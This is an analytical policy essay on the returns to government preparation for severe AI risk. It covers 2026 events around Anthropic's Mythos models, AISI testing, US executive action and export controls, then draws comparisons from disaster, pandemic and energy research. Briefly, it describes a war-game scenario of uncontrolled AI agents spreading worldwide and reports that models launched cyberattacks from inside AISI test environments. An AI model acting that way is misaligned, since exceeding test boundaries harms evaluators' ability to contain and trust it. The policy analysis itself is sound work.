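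CISA held a second exercise in September with companies that use AI in running vital infrastructure. Participants tested a draft playbook for sharing information during AI incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook was the main product of both exercises. Judging by their stated aims, the exercises were about incidents at organisations that use AI. The problem in 2026 was different because the model could find flaws in almost everyone's software.

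*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a more extreme scenario at RAND, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts.

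The participants most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They also wanted a detailed response plan, but thought the United States had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out.

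They did identify some "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. This is looser than the strict sense of the term, since isolating a data centre wastes money if there is no attack.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. Then a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards,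 so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also didn't know which parts of their infrastructure were most exposed, and had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Peter Huang, a participant in another simulation, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*.

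These exercises are cheap. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. That time would cost roughly $240,000 at about $170 an hour, based on the $342,000 a year that CNAS allows for a CAISI employee. RAND's work on the scenarios would add to this.

Exercises are a good way to find gaps, because someone asks for a plan and nobody can produce it, but they can't show how much harm the plan would have prevented. RAND's team writes both halves of the scenario in advance, so the AI agents spread no matter what the participants decide in the first half. Researchers could learn more by giving a response plan to half the groups and comparing their decisions with the other groups'. But any estimate of lives or money saved would still depend on what the designers assumed about the attack.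 Exercises also can't show how likely the crisis is, since participants have to accept that it is happening.

### April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

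Anthropic released the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, which is more than IFP thinks CAISI needs for a year. The company had been discussing the model with US officials, but it designed the restricted release itself.

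Governments had some warning that such a model was coming. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The first rate implies nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview far exceeded even the faster trend. In November 2025 CNAS also urged the US government to improve its ability to detect AI risks and contain serious incidents.

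Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview almost at once. It had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and it had been testing the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

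AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI cautioned that the test did not show the model could break into a well-defended system, because the practice network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

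On 13 May AISI published results for a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on the first attack.

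The United States improvised more. IFP describes a hastily assembled White House task force and an impromptu meeting to which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of banks. CISA, which had run the two exercises in 2024, still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after the announcement, although dozens of private organisations did. It therefore could not use the model to look for flaws in the systems it was supposed to protect.

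### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a long government review would delay products. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

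BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the May draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts could be right if officials had made most of the cuts by then.

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies had 30 days, until 2 July, to:

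- strengthen the defences of federal computer systems
- help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence
- set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

They had until 1 August to design a secret test of models' cyber abilities. The head of the NSA would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on new models explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

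The order filled real gaps. A threshold for dangerous models, for example, is close to what the European officials had lacked in their exercise. But the order came with no new money, and the Treasury had not requested any to run the clearinghouse in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the order's tasks resembled those in President Biden's revoked order of 2023, so the government was partly rebuilding what it had abandoned 16 months earlier.

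CAISI, which already tested frontier models, does not appear in the order. The order gave the main decision to the NSA director and only a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent body.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, which had been told to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish its research as far as possible.

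Budd mainly argued that CAISI had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's latest assessment of a DeepSeek model had appeared on 1 May, weeks before the halt. He also thought that published tests helped other researchers design better ones.

There is a case for keeping details of a test secret when they would show attackers which model to use or how to get past its safeguards. But AISI published Mythos Preview's success rates and the weaknesses of its own tests without giving instructions for an attack. CAISI could publish the same kind of information while keeping dangerous details secret.

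### The Fable ban

In the same week as the Wall Street Journal's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, which only selected users could access. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that night, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

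The ban was aimed at foreigners, including citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that the company could not easily restrict access by nationality alone. American customers therefore lost the models too. The Associated Press called the ban the most significant US step so far to restrict advanced AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026).

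Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation. The ban was legally consistent with the order, because the Commerce Department used separate powers that the order left untouched. But a developer reading the order would have had no reason to expect the ban.

Anthropic objected to how the government had handled the matter, but not to officials being able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted them to use "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

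Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Leicht's August commentary, *Locked Down*, says Anthropic also had to explain at length how its filters made Fable refuse dangerous requests. If so, technical evidence did matter, but the company supplied it after the ban had begun.

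Chatham House, a British think tank, found that governments in earlier crises more often used powers they already had than created new ones, and this episode fits that pattern. Export controls were available, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to restricting one dangerous ability. The ban resembles the unprepared government's blunt response in the decision tree. Nobody has published an estimate of what the 18 days cost Anthropic and its customers, or of how much harm the ban prevented.

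### Which preparations made a difference

| Preparation | Available in April 2026? | Used? | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | At least in draft | No public sign of it | None |
| CAISI's model testing | Yes | Yes, apparently including Fable before the ban | Little, according to Transformer |
| AISI's model testing | Yes | Yes, on two versions of Mythos Preview | Gave developers weaknesses to repair, no known effect on the ban |
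| US threshold for dangerous models | No | Due 1 August | None on the ban |
| US clearinghouse for software flaws | No | Due 2 July | None on the ban |
| Export controls | Yes, for other purposes | Yes, on 12 June | Took both models offline |

The only government tool known to have changed a model's availability was not designed for that purpose. For CAISI's tests to have more weight in the decision, the centre needed a settled role, such as a rule that officials must consider its assessment before restricting a model. More money alone would not have been enough.

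Britain was better informed, with several years of comparable tests, early access, and published results that included advice on how organisations could defend themselves. But the decision about Fable was the US government's to make. British users lost the model along with everyone else, and on its face the ban also covered AISI's British testers. Britain's response therefore shows the value of an established testing body, but not how a well-informed government would have used the power to restrict a model. Testing is also risky in itself. According to Leicht, Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside AISI's test environments.

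IFP concluded that the US government was "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warning. IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, so it had a reason to stress the failures. But its strongest evidence, CISA's lack of access, is specific and hard to reconcile with good preparation.

The administration gives a more favourable account in the June order. It credits America's lead in AI partly to its removal of regulations, and says the new dangers are a reason for agencies to coordinate with one another and work with companies voluntarily. Some of what happened supports this account. Anthropic consulted officials and limited the first release without any law requiring it, and the government produced a broad plan within two months. But this depended on the developer being cautious. If a company had published a similar model in April without these steps, the government would have had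 no time to write a plan.

By August the system was becoming less voluntary. According to Leicht, officials had stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Project Glasswing and had told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily. The administration also refused to publish its long-awaited framework for access to frontier models. CAISI was involved again, but developers and the public could not check the rules it was helping to apply. Leicht fears that control will pass to intelligence agencies, which outsiders can't easily scrutinise, and wants Congress and independent evaluators to share that control.

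### Calls for a way to slow down

The June order covers models that a company is about to share. A second set of demands in 2026 concerned an earlier stage, when a company uses its own AI to build more powerful AI. In an open letter signed on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing could mean slowing down at a dangerous point without stopping AI research.

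Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them, and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

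The order's voluntary review could not enforce such a wait. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it, but does not restrict how the developer uses the model internally. The Fable ban kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from two models, but did not forbid the company from training another. Enforcing a wait would require evaluators who can tell when a model has started helping with research. An international agreement would also depend on methods for checking what workloads chips are running, which are still at the research stage.

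David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. The objection has some force, because a large developer can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. The heads of rival companies supported the September call, but that doesn't rebut the objection, since established companies may share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

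On the other hand, the waiting period would burden the company with the strongest model most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. The law's effect would depend largely on which companies it covers and who sets the threshold. If it applied only to the few largest developers and an independent agency wrote the tests, it would protect those developers less from newcomers. If the companies wrote the tests, Sacks would have a stronger case.

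### The version nobody can observe

Nobody can count the attacks that a better-prepared US government would have prevented in 2026, although the account above shows what each institution knew and did. Comparing the United States with Britain helps only a little, because Britain did not have to make the same decisions and most of the developers were American.

Suppose CISA had received Mythos Preview on 7 April and used it to find serious flaws in the software that controls water systems. A few weeks' head start could have been worth more than CAISI's whole annual budget if an attacker would otherwise have found those flaws before they were repaired. If not, the earlier access would have saved nothing.

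## Evidence from other fields: disasters, pandemics and energy saving

Nobody has measured the return on preparing for severe AI risk, because serious incidents have been few and governments have only begun to prepare. Analysts therefore use evidence from other fields. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on AI incident scenarios whose costs, from millions to billions of dollars, are based on comparable cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Such comparisons help estimate the size of a loss, but not *r*, the share of it that a precaution would avoid. Researchers have come closer to measuring *r* for natural disasters, pandemics and wasted energy.

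### Disasters

The best-known estimates of how much disaster precautions save are in *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a summary of a 619-page study by the congressionally chartered National Institute of Building Sciences. The researchers estimate how much damage floods, storms, earthquakes and fires would do over a building's life, with and without a precaution. They divide the avoided loss by the precaution's extra cost to get a benefit-cost ratio, then combine local results into a national one.

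| Precaution | Cost ($ billion) | Benefit ($ billion) | Overall ratio | Lowest and highest ratio by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following current building codes, for one year's new buildings | 1.2 | 13 | 11:1 | 6 (river flood) to 12 (earthquake) |
| Going beyond the codes, for one year's new buildings | 4 | 16 | 4:1 | 4 (earthquake, wildfire) to 7 (storm surge) |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | 520 | 2,200 | 4:1 | 2 (wildfire) to 13 (earthquake) |
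| Strengthening water, power, roads and telecoms (case studies) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4:1 | 3 (earthquake) to 8 (river flood) |
| Federal grants since 1995 | 27 | 160 | 6:1 | 3 (earthquake, wildfire) to 7 (river flood) |

Basic protection brings the highest return. Following current building codes for hurricane winds saves $10 for each dollar spent, while going beyond them saves $5. For earthquakes, the figures are $12 and $4. The return also depends heavily on location, and in the most exposed places the earthquake codes save as much as $32 per dollar.

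Protection also costs less when it is part of something people need anyway. A school gymnasium that doubles as a storm shelter saves about $8 for every dollar spent, compared with $4.25 for a safe room in a house, because the only extra cost is strengthening the gymnasium.

Some of the ratios depend on contestable assumptions. Preventing deaths, injuries and trauma accounts for $62 billion of the $70 billion in benefits from federal wind grants. Without it, the grants would return about 60 cents on the dollar, so the result depends heavily on the value researchers put on a life. Protecting existing homes from wildfire might cost from $53 billion to $240 billion, which puts the ratio between 8:1 and 2:1.

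The organisations that paid for the research also had a stake in its findings. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), the sponsors of earlier editions included the International Code Council, which writes the model building codes, and an insurers' institute that runs one of the stricter standards. That does not make the ratios wrong, but they are forecasts from a model that includes many disasters that have not happened yet.

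### Why the ratios do not transfer to AI

These ratios depend heavily on knowing how often disasters happen. Suppose that raising a house's ground floor costs $3,000 and would prevent $60,000 of damage in a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The average saving is $600 a year. In 2018 the institute's researchers began assuming a building life of 75 years instead of 50, according to the non-profit EESI. Over 75 years, the savings are worth about $17,800 today at a discount rate of 3 percent, a ratio of about 6:1. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the ratio falls to just under 3:1.

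Suppose nobody knows whether such a flood comes once in 20 years or once in 1,000. At the 3 percent rate, the ratio could be anything from 30:1 to 0.6:1, so the same work could save far more money than it costs, or less. Flood engineers can narrow the range with decades of river measurements. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and one would soon be out of date because the models keep changing.

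Unlike floods, thieves also respond to defences. A raised floor works as well in the second flood as in the first, but a spy who finds a developer's network well protected may bribe an employee instead. An engineer can test a stronger roof in a wind tunnel and expect the result to hold for years, whereas a mock attack on an AI company tests only the methods that the testers thought of at the time.

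Most of the ratios are for physical changes to buildings and equipment. The institute lists the value of government warning systems and business continuity plans as an open question. These are the closest equivalents to a body that tests AI models and a plan for an AI emergency, so the disaster research offers little help with the estimates AI policy most needs.

### What pandemic preparedness costs

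Pandemics resemble severe AI risk more closely, since they are rare, cross borders and vary enormously in size. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) calls preparing for them a "no-regrets investment". The panel estimates that COVID-19 caused about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. In 2021 it asked for another $15 billion a year in international funding, but governments provided far less.

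The 2022 *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness* by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to invest $31.1 billion a year in total, including at least $10.5 billion in new international money. The output lost to COVID-19 would have paid for more than 440 years of this spending, but that comparison assumes the spending would have prevented the whole loss.

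Average losses are a fairer basis for comparison. The panel cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost more than $700 billion a year on average, including the value of lost lives. Spending $31.1 billion would then be worthwhile if it reduced those losses by 4.4 percent. If the true average is a tenth as large, the spending would have to reduce losses by 44 percent.

In *Closing the Deal?*, Von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) dispute the panel's figures. They argue that outbreaks seem more frequent partly because laboratories have become better at detecting them, much as the number of entries in an AI incident database depends on where its editors look. They add that forecasts of future deaths rely heavily on plagues from before antibiotics, and that much of the cost of COVID-19 came from lockdowns, which a government might not repeat. The Brownstone Institute, a prominent opponent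 of lockdowns, funded their work. Their point about detection is still good, because many poor countries had hardly any laboratories in the 1960s.

They also criticise the 300:1 return that the panel promised in 2021 on spending of at least $34 billion a year. To achieve that, each year's spending would have to prevent about $10 trillion of losses. For a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 once every 50 years, the ratio would be about 8:1 if the spending prevented the pandemic completely and 4:1 if it prevented half the loss. These are still good returns, similar to those on disaster precautions, but they depend on guesses about frequency and *r*.

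Whether preparedness is a no-regret measure in the strict sense depends on its everyday benefits. The panel says preparedness saves lives every day, because the same laboratories and clinics deal with ordinary disease. Von Agris and colleagues reply that the money has other uses. A health ministry might save more lives, for example, by spending it on malaria, which receives about $3.9 billion a year worldwide.

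### Vaccines and masks

Earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, which carries instructions to cells, so that it caused less inflammation. After the MERS coronavirus appeared in 2012, US government scientists and their partners worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best prepares the immune system. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine designers could use both discoveries immediately. Moderna began testing its vaccine on volunteers in March, and Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine in December. COVID-19 vaccines have since prevented millions of deaths.

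Luck played a part too, because the new virus belonged to a family that scientists had already studied. The vaccines also could not make up for other missing preparations. The Center for Global Development's *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays* points out that the world had no ready cash to buy them and no way to buy on a large scale for everyone at once. Low- and middle-income countries suffered nearly two-thirds of the lost output.

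The United States failed to maintain its stockpile of N95 masks, which filter fine particles. The government gave out most of them during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 it had roughly 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. Another 100 million masks would have cost around $100 million. They would not have lasted long, but they could have protected hospital staff while factories increased production.

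Vaccine researchers kept their skills current by working on other diseases, but a stockpile of masks loses its value unless someone pays to renew it. Testing new AI models every month should keep a team's skills current in the same way. CISA's playbook is more like the stockpile, because there is no public sign that anyone used it in 2026.

### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

COVID-19 also tested a general measure of preparedness. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first but then had one of the worst outcomes among rich countries in the pandemic.

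Early studies found that the scores were poor predictors. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found no correlation between a country's score and how quickly it detected the virus or how many people died. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found that US state scores also mostly failed to predict deaths in 2020.

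The link between preparedness and pandemic deaths can reverse depending on when countries are compared. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied Britain and the larger EU countries. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths per person (−0.55).

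*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries, allowing for differences such as age and income. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower in countries where citizens trusted each other more. If that link is causal, raising this trust to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections by about 40 percent.

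Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable result. Well-prepared countries tend to record deaths more fully and to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. To adjust for both, the researchers divided each country's estimated excess deaths (those above the number expected in normal times) by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. A country with 15,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 10,000, would have a ratio of 1.5.

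The correlation between scores and excess deaths was weakly positive (0.11) before the age adjustment and negative (−0.39) after it. With income taken into account, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Another study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, supports the point about records. It found no relationship between preparedness and reported cases 100 days after a country's first case, but better-prepared countries had fewer infections after correction for missed cases.

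Ledesma and colleagues found the link using death estimates from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The link disappeared when they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which depend more on reported deaths. Several of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

The scores may partly measure wealth and good government. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries, most of them fairly rich. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. Of the six parts of the index, only early detection and the part covering political, social and economic conditions had a statistically significant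 link with deaths.

The most reasonable conclusion is that pandemic preparedness probably helped somewhat, but that a government's score for capacity on paper is a poor guide to how well it will use that capacity. Researchers could not settle whether preparedness helped even with data on nearly 180 countries and millions of deaths, and there is far less evidence about AI testing bodies.

### The energy-efficiency gap

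Energy saving, one of the three steps that James Baker recommended in 1989, was the classic no-regret measure. Yet people pass up many investments, such as insulation, that engineers say would save them money. Economists call this the energy-efficiency gap.

People often don't take energy-saving measures that seem to pay for themselves. The usual explanations are that they don't know about the measures, can't borrow the money, or care too little about future savings. A landlord may also refuse to pay for insulation when the tenant pays the heating bill. If these explanations are right, a government can make people better off by informing or subsidising them. But the measures may also save less than engineers predict, or have costs that the engineers left out.

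In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested these explanations by studying the Weatherization Assistance Program in Michigan. This federal scheme has improved more than seven million low-income homes across the country since 1976. It gives each household free insulation, a better furnace or similar improvements, worth about $5,000 on average. Before the work, an auditor enters details of the house into a computer model, and the programme pays only for measures that the model predicts will save enough energy to cover their cost.

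The researchers could not bar anyone from applying, so they randomly chose about a quarter of roughly 34,000 households and encouraged them to apply. Canvassers made almost 7,000 initial home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. They helped people gather documents and sometimes drove them to the programme's offices.

About 6 percent of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with less than 1 percent of the others. The campaign cost about $1,050 for each additional home that the programme improved. Encouragement raised the share of households that applied by 13 percentage points, but the share that had the work done by only 5, because many dropped out along the way.

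The encouragement was assigned at random, so the two groups were otherwise alike. The researchers could compare the energy use of the whole groups and attribute the difference to the extra homes that had the work done. Those homes used about 20 percent less energy, a much smaller saving than the model had predicted.

| For homes that joined because of the encouragement | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
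| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Value of the savings over the life of the work | $9,810 | $2,349 |
| Average cost of the work | | $4,585 |

The two dollar figures are not quite comparable, because the prediction used a lower discount rate, 3 percent, which gives more weight to future savings. At that rate, the actual savings would be worth about $2,900, still far less than the cost. If the households had paid for the work themselves, their return would have been about −2.3 percent a year. For society as a whole, the return was −7.8 percent, even including the benefits of less pollution.

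The most likely cause is the computer model, which overestimated how much gas the homes had used before the work by more than 25 percent. The researchers also measured indoor temperatures to check whether people had used the savings to keep their homes warmer, and found no significant difference. They did not find that the programme had overpaid for the work or that inexperienced contractors were to blame.

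The experiment covered poor households in one cold state, so it doesn't show that all energy saving is a bad investment. The Department of Energy has claimed large health benefits from the programme, which would improve the result, but Fowlie and colleagues found the department's evidence weak. Other studies have also found that energy savings fell well short of predictions.

### Hidden costs

Few households took part, and the low savings do not explain this, because the work was free to them and would have reduced their bills by more than $200 a year. But applying took time, and households had to provide earnings records, social security cards and the deeds to the house, with no guarantee of acceptance. The engineers' calculation included none of this. Some people may also have distrusted the offer.

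The same puzzle exists in AI security, where in 2024 the leading developers had still not fully taken the eight urgent steps that RAND listed. Hidden costs, such as lost working time, may be part of the reason. A study measuring that lost time would help show how much these costs matter, and would be cheap compared with a new data centre.

Forecasts of benefits need the same check. In Michigan, only about 30 percent of the predicted energy savings appeared. If government testing of AI models similarly prevented only 30 percent as much damage as the break-even example assumed, the probability of the risk needed for testing to break even would rise from 3.2 percent to about 11 percent. Spending on testing could still be sensible, but fewer people would think so.

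### Successful prevention is hard to see

The National Institute of Building Sciences describes a California brewery whose owner spent $11 million strengthening it shortly before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion. A brewery that spent the same amount but never had an earthquake would not appear in a fact sheet, although its decision might have been equally wise.

Even a completely successful precaution against a pandemic or an AI risk may leave no evidence that it worked. If health workers stop an outbreak in one village, nobody knows whether it would have spread around the world. Likewise, nobody knows whether AISI's testing has prevented any attacks. Failures lead to inquiries, but voters have little reason to reward the prevention of a disaster they never saw. The evidence therefore tends to understate what good precautions achieve.

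This does not justify assuming that every precaution works, because a year can also pass without incident when the precaution was useless. The Michigan researchers avoided both errors by using a comparison group. There are too few frontier developers for a similar experiment, but mock attacks before and after a repair would be a partial substitute.

| AI measure | What carries over | What does not |
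|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Skills that people built beforehand and kept using saved time in 2020. | Studies of preparedness scores cannot show how much harm AI testing prevents. |
| Weight security | The first layer of protection usually brings the highest return, and lost working time is a real cost. | Disaster ratios of 4:1 or 11:1 do not apply to thieves who adapt to defences. |
| Compute tracking | A system that works on paper may disappoint in ordinary use, and paperwork can put off honest users. | Weather records give the frequency of storms, but nobody knows how often tracking would prevent a severe AI incident. |
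| Incident recording | Those who count more carefully can look worse, and aviation shows that protection from punishment encourages reports. | Excess deaths provide a check on poor COVID-19 records, but there is no equivalent for AI incidents. |

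## Elections, surveys and budget decisions: why cheap preparations go unfunded

Congress has never given CAISI more than $10 million a year, although members of both parties say it needs more. Researchers can test at least six possible explanations for why cheap precautions like this go unfunded.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Voters do not reward prevention | Spending on it wins no votes |
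| The benefits go mostly to other people, including foreigners | Countries and companies leave the work to one another |
| The agency has no constituency | Better-connected programmes get the money |
| The measure has become partisan | Its budget depends on who is in power |
| Governments can't pay enough to hire experts | Posts stay empty even when there is money |
| The measure costs more than its advocates admit | Officials who examine the cost lose interest |

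### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

The best-known evidence about voters comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of election results, federal spending and disaster damage from almost all of the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they added up federal spending in each county over the previous three years. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood barriers and emergency planning.

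A county on a hurricane coast differs from a mountain county in many ways besides disaster spending. The researchers therefore looked at how each county's vote changed when its own spending changed, after removing nationwide swings for or against the president's party.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Gain of 0.77 percentage points when spending rises from $1 to $10 a person | None detected |
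| Effect on later disaster damage | None detected | 1 percent more spending cuts damage by about 0.1 percent |
| Does spending rise after a disaster? | Yes | No clear sign of it |

At that rate, about $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Politicians behaved as if they knew this. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly at the previous election received more relief, and spending shifted from preparedness towards relief. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for terrorist attacks.

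Neglecting preparedness was expensive. A 1 percent increase in spending on it over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood barriers keep reducing damage after that. Discounting later savings by 4 percent a year and allowing for 6 percent annual wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

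The margin of error in the underlying estimate means the $15 figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The National Institute of Building Sciences used a different method and calculated a return of $6 per dollar on federal grants, which falls within that range. The $15 is also an average over past projects, so the next project would save less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones.

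Who received the money explains the voting pattern better than voters' impatience does. Impatience is a weak explanation because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and showed no response to relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Over 99 percent of preparedness spending buys shared protection, as would almost all spending on testing AI models.

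Disasters can make voters care about prevention, but often not for long. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of the city's residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of its voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which probably exaggerates the fall.

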